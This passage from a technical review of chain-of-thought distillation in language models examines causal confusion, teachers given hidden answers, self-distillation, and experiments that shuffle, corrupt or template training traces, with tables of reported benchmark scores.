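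*PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the task is to write a string of identical bits. The teacher has a hidden random bit and writes it at every position, so it always succeeds. In training, the student writes random bits and the teacher supplies its hidden bit as the correct token at each position. Nothing in the student's prefix reveals that bit, so the student's best prediction stays at 50%, and it writes a correct ten-bit string only once in 512 attempts on average. Training on the teacher's own strings would work better, because the student would learn to repeat its first bit, and a string of all zeros or all ones counts as correct. Latching onto the first bit helps here for the same reason that committing to a proof method is harmless, which is that more than one choice is acceptable.

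Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, draw a practical rule from robotics: giving the teacher extra information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it will perceive later. A driving program trained with the exact positions of other cars can teach one that has only a camera, because the camera shows the cars. A question doesn't show its answer the way a camera shows cars, though a capable student can work the answer out. Human-written demonstrations raise the same difficulty because the person may know more than the model, as the forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out.

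A model can take a shortcut from question to answer without any extra information. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) estimates how much a model's answer depends causally on its written reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the estimate was close to zero for nearly every question. On grade-school mathematics, it tended to be higher for problems requiring several steps of arithmetic. When a teacher's answer bypasses its trace, the trace accompanies the answer but does not cause it. A student can also learn its own shortcut if a question's wording predicts the answer well enough, as it may when training problems share templates.

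The filter that keeps only traces with correct answers can create a hidden cause where there was none. If a teacher that guesses replaces the expert in the two-box example, it finds the prize in about 500 of 1,000 attempts, and the developers keep those 500. In the remaining data, the opened box always contains the prize, as if an informed expert had produced the records. In mathematics, the guess might be whether to factor an expression or to substitute a variable. The filter selects guesses by their answers, so the student sees only guesses that worked. The student may choose methods at least as well as the teacher did, but it gets little practice in abandoning one. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) makes the related objection that the filter discards failed attempts and what they reveal about how the reasoning goes wrong. The filter also lets through the kind of faulty trace that Ho and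 colleagues found, and *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) adds examples of steps that are correct but irrelevant to the solution.

### Equal frequency, different function

A student can match a teacher's wording without matching what the wording does. In an invented example, a teacher gets 20% of its steps wrong and writes "Wait" after 90% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 steps, it writes "Wait" 220 times, after 180 of the 200 wrong steps and 40 of the 800 right ones.

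A student that makes errors at the same rate but can't detect them minimizes its loss by giving "Wait" a probability of 22% after every step. In 1,000 steps, it writes the word after 44 wrong steps and 176 right ones, again 220 times in total.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Steps followed by "Wait" | 22% | 22% |
| Uses of "Wait" that follow an error | 82% | 20% |
| Errors followed by "Wait" | 90% | 22% |

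Counting reflection words measures only the top row. The difference does affect the training loss, but only slightly. At the point where the teacher either writes "Wait" or goes on, the average loss is about 0.53 for the student and 0.22 for a model that reproduces the teacher's rule. The gap of 0.30 is the leftover loss in the result of Hossain and colleagues, where the missing information here is whether an error is present. Averaged over a 50-token step, the gap is about 0.006 per token.

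The student's "Wait" may improve its reasoning, whereas switching on a car's brake light at random would not improve the driving, because the student's earlier tokens are inputs to its later steps. The word may prompt the student to redo the last step, and if a second attempt is more reliable than the first, it works as a random spot check. It would catch at most 22% of the errors, and four-fifths of the checks would be on steps that were already right.

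### A test for causal confusion

Is this student causally confused? In the account that de Haan and colleagues give, a cloned policy is confused when it fails because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. For traces, that comes down to three conditions:

1. A feature accompanies the teacher's choice of token without causing it.
2. The student relies on that feature.
3. The reliance does harm when conditions change.

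The student that writes "Wait" at random doesn't qualify, because it relies on no feature. It lacks an ability, which is a different fault.

Suppose instead that 300 of the 1,000 steps are long, and that half of the long steps are wrong but only 50 of the 700 short ones are. The teacher's response still depends only on whether a step is wrong, so it writes "Wait" after 47.5% of the long steps and about 11% of the short ones. A student that can't detect errors but can tell long steps from short ones will learn these two rates. It flags 38% of the errors instead of 22%, so length is a helpful cue on these problems. Now suppose the problems change so that 80% of the steps are long and the error rate is 20% for both long and short steps. The teacher still writes "Wait" after 22% of steps, but the student writes it after 40%, and only a fifth of those follow an error. This student meets all three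 conditions.

To test the first condition, a researcher can rewrite the teacher's prefix to make a step longer without changing its content, and see whether the teacher's next token changes. Testing the second requires the same edit on the student's side. Testing the third requires problems in which the feature occurs without the cause, or the cause without the feature. A student that adopts its teacher's bullet points has copied a surface feature, but it is confused only if the bullet points make its later choices worse.

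Experiments on traces use two kinds of edit, and their results are easy to confuse. Researchers can edit the training traces and train a new student, which shows what is necessary for the gain from distillation, or they can edit the text that an already trained student reads, which shows what that student uses. Suppose they delete every "Wait" from the training data and the new student scores as well as the old one. The word then wasn't necessary for the gain, but the old student may still depend on it, and its score could fall if someone deleted the word from its traces as it wrote them. These results would be compatible because they concern different students.

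Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They fine-tuned a model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 55% to 20% when the responses had been written with the solution in view, but only to 51% when they had not. Correct answers alone were not enough to preserve its ability, but the responses in the harmful set were also about one-sixth as long and contained far fewer reflection words, so the comparison doesn't show which property caused the larger drop. The planted totals of Sinha and colleagues instead change the input to a model that has already been trained. Such edits can produce text unlike anything the model would normally encounter, and a drop in its score may then reflect the strangeness of the text. A control edit that is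 equally strange but leaves the content alone, like the neutral sentences in the grid task, helps separate the effect of strangeness from the effect of the changed content.

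## Rationales written with the answer in view

Developers who have the correct answers to their training questions often show them to the teacher and ask only for an explanation. This produces a rationale for every question, even those the teacher would have got wrong. When a teacher sees only the question, the steps it writes help it find the answer. With the answer in its prompt, it can instead start from the conclusion and write something that sounds like a reason for it.

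One training question is who can probably pitch a baseball faster, (A) a nerd or (B) a bodybuilder. The teacher wrote a sentence that names B in its first few words and then adds that bodybuilders tend to be stronger. It took the B from its prompt, which included the answer. A student that has to write such a sentence has only the question, so it must guess the answer before it gives a reason for it.

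Hossain and colleagues show that the best such student argues for each answer with the probability that it is correct given the question. Suppose the question makes B 60% likely. The student then argues for B 60% of the time and for A 40% of the time. Every rationale in its training data argued for the correct answer, so after arguing for A it answers A with near certainty. It is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always answered B, yet it is almost certain of every answer. As in the two-box example, the student mistakenly treats its own choice as evidence of something only the expert knew.

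Writing a rationale can still help if it brings up a relevant fact, for instance that rough surfaces cause more friction. So it takes an experiment to find out where the gains from such rationales come from.

### Moving and scrambling the rationale

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher each question with its correct label and collected rationales averaging about 36 tokens. They fine-tuned three students of about 2 billion parameters or fewer (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, OpenbookQA tests elementary science, and QuaRel contains comparisons like the one about the pitcher. They trained some students to write the rationale before the label and others to write the label first.

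On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on labels alone, 67.2% with the rationale before the label, and 70.9% with the rationale after it. The three setups ranked the same way for every student model on every question set.

A model writes from left to right, so a label that comes first can depend only on the question. We could stop the student right after the label and its score would not change. The gain from a rationale in that position must therefore already be in the student's weights, and reasoning at test time can't explain it. With $q$ for the question, $r$ for the rationale and $a$ for the answer, the two orders divide up the same probability differently:

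$$\log p(r,a\mid q)=\log p(r\mid q)+\log p(a\mid q,r)=\log p(a\mid q)+\log p(r\mid q,a)$$

When the rationale comes first, the student has to predict it without the answer, which the teacher had in its prefix. Putting the label first removes this difference, because the student then also has the answer when it predicts the rationale. This may partly explain why label-first training works better. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly suggest that students trained this way get the extra supervision without having to produce a coherent rationale before they answer.

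They also changed the rationales themselves. These are GPT-2's scores on CommonsenseQA, in percent:

| Added to the label in training | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | 34.6 | 69.6 |
| 15 key tokens from the rationale | – | 71.3 |
| The 15 key tokens, shuffled | – | 71.2 |
| 15 words similar to the label | – | 63.8 |

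When the rationale came after the label, shuffling its words lowered GPT-2's score by about one point. A student model can't learn inferences from a scrambled sentence, so most of the gain from training on rationales must have come from the words in them.

The drop to 34.6% is only weak evidence that coherent reasoning matters when it comes first, because this student had to write its own scrambled text before answering, which may be harmful in itself. Under the same treatment, Gemma-2B scored 20.5% on QuaRel, where random guessing gets 50%. Wrong choices alone are unlikely to explain a score that low, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they masked tokens instead. Students trained on heavily masked rationales placed before the label often wrote mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

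Wadhwa and colleagues identified the key tokens by estimating how much each token of a rationale contributed to a model's prediction of the label. For the pitcher question, the key tokens included "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that merely resembled the label gave almost no gain, so the useful words seem to be those that connect the question to its answer. Learning to predict "strength" after the question and answer may reinforce an association that the student also uses when it picks a label. Consistent with this, GPT-2 students trained with the rationale after the label reached their answer in earlier layers than students trained on labels alone. Wadhwa and colleagues say they have not fully worked out the mechanism.

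These students gained from rationales without learning to reason from them, but that doesn't establish causal confusion, because nobody tested whether relying on these words hurt them when conditions changed. The study also didn't include a teacher that wrote rationales without seeing the label, so we can't tell how much the label changed the rationales.

### From choosing an answer to working one out

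The finding that word order doesn't matter probably doesn't extend to long mathematical traces. GPT-2 could answer 63% of the CommonsenseQA questions without any rationale because it only had to recognize the best of five options. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a student that wrote the answer first would have to do the whole calculation inside the network before its first token. Fifteen well-chosen words in the training data would hardly make up for that. Ho and colleagues had already found signs of this difference, as rationales more than doubled their largest student's score on arithmetic but lowered it on a commonsense quiz. Other researchers have tested long mathematical traces by damaging them directly.

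The hidden-answer problem also extends to mathematics, and it may be worse there because the student can't guess the answer from the question. Kim and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer 100 fairly hard problems with different amounts of help. Without help, it got 30% right, and its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 reflection words. With a full solution in its prompt, including the thinking behind it, the model got 98% right and averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 reflection words. Reflection words fell from about 14 to about 5 per thousand tokens, so the shorter length of the responses doesn't fully explain the decline. When the prompt included only the solution's short final write-up, without the thinking, the model got 78% right and still averaged 12,036 tokens and 159.8 reflection words.

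Their fine-tuning comparison, described earlier, could not separate the effect of losing these words from the effect of shorter responses. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), from much of the same team, comes closer to doing so. The researchers fine-tuned models on 800 traces that the models had generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. One model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 50% to 30%, and another's fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, or from five of the 30 problems to one. Kim and colleagues also penalized ten reflection words directly during reinforcement learning, and performance fell again, though less than under self-distillation. But the responses also got shorter, so this experiment did not isolate the effect of losing the words either.

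### Breaking the shortcut from question to answer

A student can also write a good rationale but not use it, instead predicting the answer directly from the wording of the question. Empty rationales make this more likely. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for yes-or-no questions and found that 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer.

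They changed how the teacher writes and what the student learns. Their teacher sees the correct answer $a^*$ and picks each token $t$ to maximize

$$\log P(t\mid q,a^*)+\log\frac{P(t\mid q,a^*)}{P(t\mid q,a')}$$

where $a'$ is a wrong answer or an empty string, and the probabilities also depend on the tokens written so far. The added term favors tokens that the correct answer makes more likely. Asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the ordinary teacher wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. With the added term and a wrong answer as the contrast, it wrote that the spine supports the body. Human judges found that 63% of such rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones.

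To train the student, Wang and colleagues had the teacher also argue for wrong answers. The student learned to give the wrong answer when the argument for it was in its prefix. A keyword marked these examples. Because the same question now appeared with different answers depending on the rationale, the question alone could no longer predict the answer. In effect, the training data included an intervention on the rationale.

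Wang and colleagues tested whether students used their rationales by replacing half of the tokens in them at random. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so its answers mostly didn't depend on them. Students trained with the new method lost more, as expected if they relied on the text. But they were only about as accurate as other students, and larger students were more accurate while depending less on their rationales. Using the rationale was apparently not the best way to answer questions like these.

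The new teacher may also make the hidden-answer problem worse. Its rationales depend more strongly on the correct answer, which the student doesn't have when it starts to write.

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, train the student to answer from correct rationales and to repair wrong ones. They also give less weight to examples where the rationale and answer seem to fit badly. If $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$ are the student's losses on the rationale and on the answer, the weight falls as this sum rises:

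$$\mathcal{L}_r+\mathcal{L}_a+|\mathcal{L}_r-\mathcal{L}_a| = 2\max(\mathcal{L}_r,\mathcal{L}_a)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the larger loss. A high loss can come from a bad rationale or a hard problem, so the method may give less weight to some of the examples a model could learn the most from.

A 7-billion-parameter student trained with Xie and colleagues' method averaged 52.9% over five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 44.3% for plain distillation and 31.6% for SCOTT. Most of these benchmarks came from outside the training data. Language models used as judges rated the student's rationale as supporting its own answer in 81% of cases, up from 74%. Such agreement is a weaker property than the one Wang and colleagues tested, because a student can write a rationale that fits an answer it chose by other means. Xie and colleagues also report that their student still can't reliably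 judge whether its own rationale is correct.

It's unclear how often a planted cue does harm. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. For example, correct answers about a document always contained a date, or correct answers to arithmetic problems all lay between 1 and 5. They trained models of 3 to 70 billion parameters by ordinary fine-tuning and by two methods that learn from pairs or ratings of good and bad responses. Planting the cue in more examples often lowered accuracy, but in some arithmetic settings accuracy held steady or rose. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions, and the other two methods did better on arithmetic. So it's hard to predict whether a model will use a shortcut just from its presence in the data.

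### When the teacher is a copy of the student

In 2026, many researchers took up on-policy self-distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student copy is given a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher copy is also given a worked solution, and it computes probabilities for the next token at each position in the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student learns on its own prefixes, so this method avoids the usual exposure bias, but the teacher still has information the student lacks.

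Sometimes that information shows up in the student's text. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that cited a "reference solution" it had never seen, and at one point doubted its own calculation because it did not match this imaginary solution. Such references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

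Yang and colleagues derive the same leftover loss as Hossain and colleagues and offer an explanation for the decline. Averaged over all possible solutions, the training signal points toward the best student, but each update uses only one solution, which adds an error specific to that solution. As the student nears its best, the useful part of the signal fades while the error remains, so the student starts to memorize links between problems and their solutions. The measurements fit this account. The gap between teacher and student soon stopped shrinking, but it kept shrinking when the teacher was a larger model that saw only the problem.

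A more widespread effect is that models express less uncertainty. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models this way, and all five got worse on competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while another model lost less than one point. A larger teacher that saw only the problem raised the smallest model's score to 39.2%, but when the researchers gave that teacher the solution, the score fell to 35.0%. Both runs used the same student and training setup, which is good evidence that the solution caused the drop.

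When the student wrote a word that reopens a question, such as "wait", the larger teacher supported the word if it was given only the problem and penalized it if it was also given the solution. A model that has the solution doesn't need to reconsider. With the solution, the teacher's own responses were short and still mostly successful, but its students learned to write short responses without succeeding as often.

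Even when self-distillation helps, the solution in the teacher's prompt may contribute little. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested teachers of three sizes on problems they had failed twelve times. The largest teacher solved 59% of its set with the solution in its prompt and none without it. But across the three sizes, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half contained a complete derivation of their own. The teachers also flagged only 13% to 25.5% of partial attempts that contained an error, and the two larger teachers flagged fewer with the solution than without it.

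The largest gains in the study came when the teacher's thinking mode was on and the student's was off. When Qiu and Agarwal stopped giving that teacher the solution, the students of the two larger models improved by a further 15 and 9 percentage points. The students had apparently learned something from the teacher's way of reasoning, and giving the teacher the solution interfered with this.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It also tests a variant in which the teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts. Earlier work had reported large gains for this variant in programming, but had trained and tested on the same problems. On new problems, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.5 points with this variant and gained 3.7 with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Self-distillation on chemistry questions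 raised the chemistry score from 41% to 78% but lowered the average over four other subjects by 16.6 points. Reinforcement learning raised chemistry to 69% and left the other subjects slightly better. Causal confusion would produce a large gain on familiar questions and a loss elsewhere, but so would plain overfitting, and nobody has identified the cues these students used.

These studies seem to disagree about how much the solution matters. Adhinarta and colleagues show a case where it barely changes the teacher's probabilities, while Kaur and colleagues find that it reverses the signal on some words. The difference may lie in the attempts the teacher scores, since attempts without much deliberation give a teacher that has seen the solution less to suppress. Adhinarta and colleagues' example comes from a student with thinking switched off. When Kaur and colleagues trained the same model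 on each kind of attempt, its score fell from 59.1% to 53.2% with thinking attempts but stayed at 59.0% with non-thinking ones.

Several proposed remedies keep the solution but limit its influence. Yang and colleagues reinforce or discourage an attempt based on whether its final answer is correct, and use the teacher only to set how strongly each token counts. *CEPO* (2026), which builds on this idea, reports that two standard self-distillation methods scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *DemoPSD* (2026) weakens the teacher's signal wherever teacher and student disagree most, on the theory that the hidden solution causes the largest disagreements. But some of those disagreements may come from real mistakes by the student, and there the method would weaken a useful correction.

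Others change what the teacher sees. Robert and Qader rank the final answer alone as the riskiest thing to show the teacher, because the student can't reconstruct it, but Kaur and colleagues found that it did less damage than a full solution. A teacher with the answer in its prompt can look accurate without giving useful guidance, so Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, judge a teacher by whether it scores the student's correct attempts above the wrong ones. Their best teacher by that measure saw two successful attempts and one failed attempt by the same student. Robert and Qader also describe an experiment in which a critic model kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students whose teacher saw this critique scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher saw the reference solution.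 The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the attempt, even where the student was right, while the critique changed them only at the mistakes.

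## What happens when the training traces are damaged

Word order hardly mattered in the short rationales that GPT-2 learned to write after its answer, but a step in a long mathematical trace can depend on results from many lines earlier. To find out what matters in such traces for training, several groups have damaged them in specific ways, trained a new student model on each damaged set and compared the scores.

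### Wrong digits, missing words and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family, to imitate these traces. They tested it on MATH500 (500 competition problems), OlympiadBench and two American contests, the 2024 AIME and the easier 2023 AMC.

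Each trace is a long stretch of thinking followed by a short written-up solution. To damage the order, Li and colleagues had another language model cut the thinking into steps wherever the teacher checked itself, backtracked or otherwise changed direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or swapped in steps from other problems' traces, and left the solution unchanged. To damage the content, they replaced digits with random ones, removed the reflection words, or used traces that ended in a wrong answer.

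| Training traces | Average score (%) | AIME problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 as published, 54.2 recalculated | 5 |
| Intact | 66.3 | 12 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 9 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 | 9 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 | 0 |
| All reflection words removed | 63.0 | 10 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 4 |
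| All steps replaced from other problems | 44.5 | 3 |

The published average for the untrained student appears to be an error. Its four scores average 54.2, which Li and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. With 54.2 as the average, the student trained on shuffled steps scores slightly higher than the untrained one instead of slightly lower.

Small differences in this table mean little. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points on the average, so three AIME problems account for most of the gap between intact traces and traces with wrong answers. Removing 20% of the reflection words lowered the average to 62.3, while removing 50% lowered it only to 65.9. There is no obvious reason why the milder damage should hurt more, so a gap of three or four points could easily be chance. The ten-point gap between intact and shuffled traces is harder to attribute to chance, especially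 as the score fell steadily when Li and colleagues shuffled a third of the steps (62.3), then two-thirds (57.2), then all of them.

A student can learn from traces in which 70% of the digits are random, but it fails completely when all of them are. A randomized digit still has a one-in-ten chance of being correct, so at 70% the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits 7% of the time. Because the correct digit is still about five times as common as any other, a student that picks the most probable digit can average out the noise. At 100%, every digit is equally likely, so averaging can't recover the correct one. This explanation is incomplete because the earlier digits in the prefix are corrupted too, and the student has to work out from them what the next digit should have been. It probably also relied on arithmetic it could already do.

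The collapse to 2.7% is also a reason to be cautious about the paper's subtitle, "structure, not content, is what matters". The student trained on fully random digits could do arithmetic before that training and learned to write nonsense from it. Content evidently matters a lot once there are enough errors to obscure the correct values.

### Reflection with nothing to reflect on

A student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted still learned their style. Li and colleagues report that it used 45 times as many reflection words as the untrained student and wrote nine times as many tokens. The first ratio is unstable because the untrained student almost never used such words, but the absolute counts also show a large increase. The untrained student averaged 825 tokens and almost no reflection words per AIME problem, while the trained student averaged 6,798 tokens and 90 reflection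 words.

The student's average score was 53.5%, about where it had started. It solved three more AIME problems than before and five fewer of the 40 AMC problems, and its scores on the two larger tests barely changed. Of the results here, this is the closest to a surface feature being copied without its function, since the student wrote long passages of hesitation and double-checking with almost no improvement in its scores.

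But deletion also made the responses shorter, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the student may have done worse simply because it worked for less time. Response length is less of a concern with the other two kinds of damage. When two-thirds of the steps were replaced with steps from other problems, the student wrote nearly as much per AIME problem as the one trained on intact traces (12,864 tokens against 13,088) and used more reflection words (165 against 143), but it solved six problems instead of 12. The student trained on fully shuffled steps wrote more tokens (18,054) and used more reflection words (210) than the one trained on intact traces, but it solved seven problems.

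The student trained on shuffled steps opened over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Its responses also referred to calculations that didn't exist. The student trained on replaced steps would introduce a "Case 2" with no Case 1 before it.

"Structure" in this study therefore means logical order, the way each step builds on the ones before it. Shuffling the traces hurt performance, even though a shuffled trace has the same words, number of hesitations and length as the original, and nearly the same layout. So the outward form of reasoning is not enough, though a reader could easily take the subtitle to mean that it is.

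The reflection words were unnecessary for a similar reason. When Li and colleagues removed "Wait" from a trace, the change of approach that followed it remained, so the student could learn to revise its work without writing the word.

The students that write "Wait" with no error to correct don't count as causally confused, because they reproduced their training data faithfully. In a shuffled trace, "Wait" comes first, and no error in the preceding text prompts it. Shuffling had already separated the word from its cause before the students were trained.

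### Traces written to a template

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, left good traces intact and had GPT-4o, a model without special training in reasoning, imitate their style. They first studied about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and identified four kinds of reflection phrase: noticing an error ("Wait"), checking ("Let me double-check"), trying something else ("What if") and drawing results together ("Now I see how"). They then prompted GPT-4o to use these kinds of phrase, along with four stages of problem solving, when answering questions in mathematics, science, logic and programming. GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each question, and only correct answers went into the training set. A second set contained traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its own style. Each set had 18,242 examples.

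These are the students' MATH500 scores, in percent:

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| Template traces, wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Template traces, correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The template traces gave the two smaller students about 90% of the gain that R1's traces did, and the largest student about half. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, all three students got a little under 60% of the gain from R1's traces.

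This is weaker evidence for style than the title suggests. GPT-4o's traces include words like "Wait", but they also solve the problems, with correct inferences from start to finish. To isolate the effect of the template, Lippmann and Yang would have needed a student trained on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same questions, which they did not include. They state that they don't claim style alone improves reasoning.

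The wrong-answer traces have the same limitation, since their reasoning is correct and GPT-4o-mini changed only the final answer. Training on them still helped, but the wrong answers lowered the smallest student's MATH500 score by 16 points and led the largest student to solve six fewer AIME problems. Li and colleagues saw less damage from wrong answers, perhaps because the wrong answers in their traces followed from a mistake the teacher had made. In the altered traces, the answer contradicts the reasoning, so training on them teaches a student to disregard its own reasoning when it answers.

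More strangely, the students outperformed their teacher. With the template in its prompt, GPT-4o solved five of the 30 AIME problems. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on GPT-4o's traces solved 14, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved ten. Selecting GPT-4o's successful attempts for training may explain some of this, but it's hard to see how the students could have copied so much ability from a teacher that lacked it.

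### Skills the student already had

One explanation is elicitation, meaning that training gets the student to use skills it already has. Suppose that before training, the student works through a problem carefully 30% of the time and is then right 60% of the time. Otherwise it rushes and is right 20% of the time, so its overall score is 32%. If training on traces makes it work carefully every time, its score rises to 60%, although it has learned no new inferences. Errors in the traces would then do little harm, because the student needs the traces only as examples of how to approach a problem.

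In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, on only ten worked solutions by its instruction-tuned version. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 64.0%, close to the instruction-tuned version's average of about 67%. Ten examples are too few to teach a model algebra, and the scores hardly changed when they repeated the experiment with five different random sets of ten.

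They also damaged the ten examples:

| Ten training examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with incorrect answers | 62.6 |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the answer | 46.7 |
| Answers only | 8.3 |

The student trained on bare answers did far worse than the untrained one, presumably because it had learned to skip the work. Wrong answers barely affected the score, while disordered steps lowered it by nearly 12 points, which agrees with Li and colleagues. But even disordered steps left the student well above its starting point. Here, the student seems to have learned mainly to write out its steps, which jumbled examples can still teach. Some of the gain may come from even simpler habits, such as stopping at the right place and putting the answer where the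 grading program looks for it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches format. That is probably right for this student, but the result depends heavily on the student, because imitating a format can't draw out skills a model lacks. The same ten examples raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's average over six benchmarks only from 9.9% to 10.2%, and Mistral-7B's from 3.7% to 3.9%. Both models had plenty of room to improve, since their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained more extensively, average 37.8% and 15.8%.

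In a more direct test, Li and colleagues let untrained models answer each OlympiadBench problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Models fine-tuned on long traces solved about as many problems in one attempt as the untrained models did in two to 16. Many of the problems they solved were therefore already within their reach before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models may still have learned something new, since they had to find the right answer in one response, without anyone to pick it out. That may take an ability to check their work that the untrained models lacked.

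More data can also keep helping. Yang and colleagues saw no consistent gain beyond ten examples from each of their data sources, even with 2,500, but their examples were short, tidy solutions. Li and colleagues used long traces from DeepSeek-R1, and their student model kept improving up to 64,000 examples. A model apparently needs much less data to learn to write out its steps than to learn to explore, backtrack and check its work over thousands of tokens.

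### Traces close to the student's own

Another explanation is that student models learn more from text that resembles what they would have written. The usual measure of this resemblance is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1.52 means the student typically assigns each token a probability of 66%, and a perplexity of 2.69 means 37%. Training on unfamiliar text changes the student more, but many of those changes may have more to do with notation and phrasing than with mathematics.

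In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared training on human-written solutions with training on solutions from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT. They sampled the larger model 64 times per problem and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. A 2-billion-parameter student from the same family scored 17% on MATH500 after training on the human solutions, 23% after training on the larger model's solutions with right answers, and 19% after training on those with wrong answers. On the easier GSM8K, it scored 29%, 38% and 40%, respectively.

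The correct human solutions were a weak baseline for the wrong-answer traces to beat. Training on them left the student with a score of 17% on MATH500, no better than the untrained student scored with four worked examples in its prompt. Wrong-answer traces also often contain mostly sound reasoning. When Chandra and colleagues checked ten of the teacher's wrong-answer traces by hand, six had only minor problems, while four of ten correct-answer traces had faulty reasoning. In one of those four, the teacher had to count the ways to choose four courses. It counted some combinations more than once, overlooked others, and reached the correct total of nine by luck.

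Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Three students scored between 34% and 38% after training on traces with correct answers, and between 16% and 21% after training on traces with wrong answers. Both sets of traces came from the same teacher, so familiarity can't explain the difference.

To test familiarity directly, Chandra and colleagues asked the teacher model to paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. The 2-billion-parameter student's score rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter student's rose from 30% to 37%, higher than its score with the teacher's own correct solutions. But the smaller student's perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small drop to explain such gains. The paraphrases may have helped in other ways. In the paper's example, the paraphrase explicitly mentions the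 formula for the area of a circle, which the human solution only implies, and adds the answer line that the prompt asks for.

Their last experiment shows a limit of this explanation. They had the teacher write traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct traces. One of the wrong traces multiplies the number of lemons per gallon of lemonade by the square root of 24 for no reason.

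| Share of fully flawed traces | Loss at the start of training | MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8 |
| Human solutions, for comparison | 0.86 | 17 |

The mixtures were all about equally familiar to the student, and more familiar than the human solutions, yet the score fell by almost two-thirds. The inferences in a trace must therefore matter for some reason other than how natural they sound to the student. A few bad traces do limited harm, but a student trained entirely on nonsense scores below the 12% it got before training with no examples in its prompt.

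### A better solution can be a worse lesson

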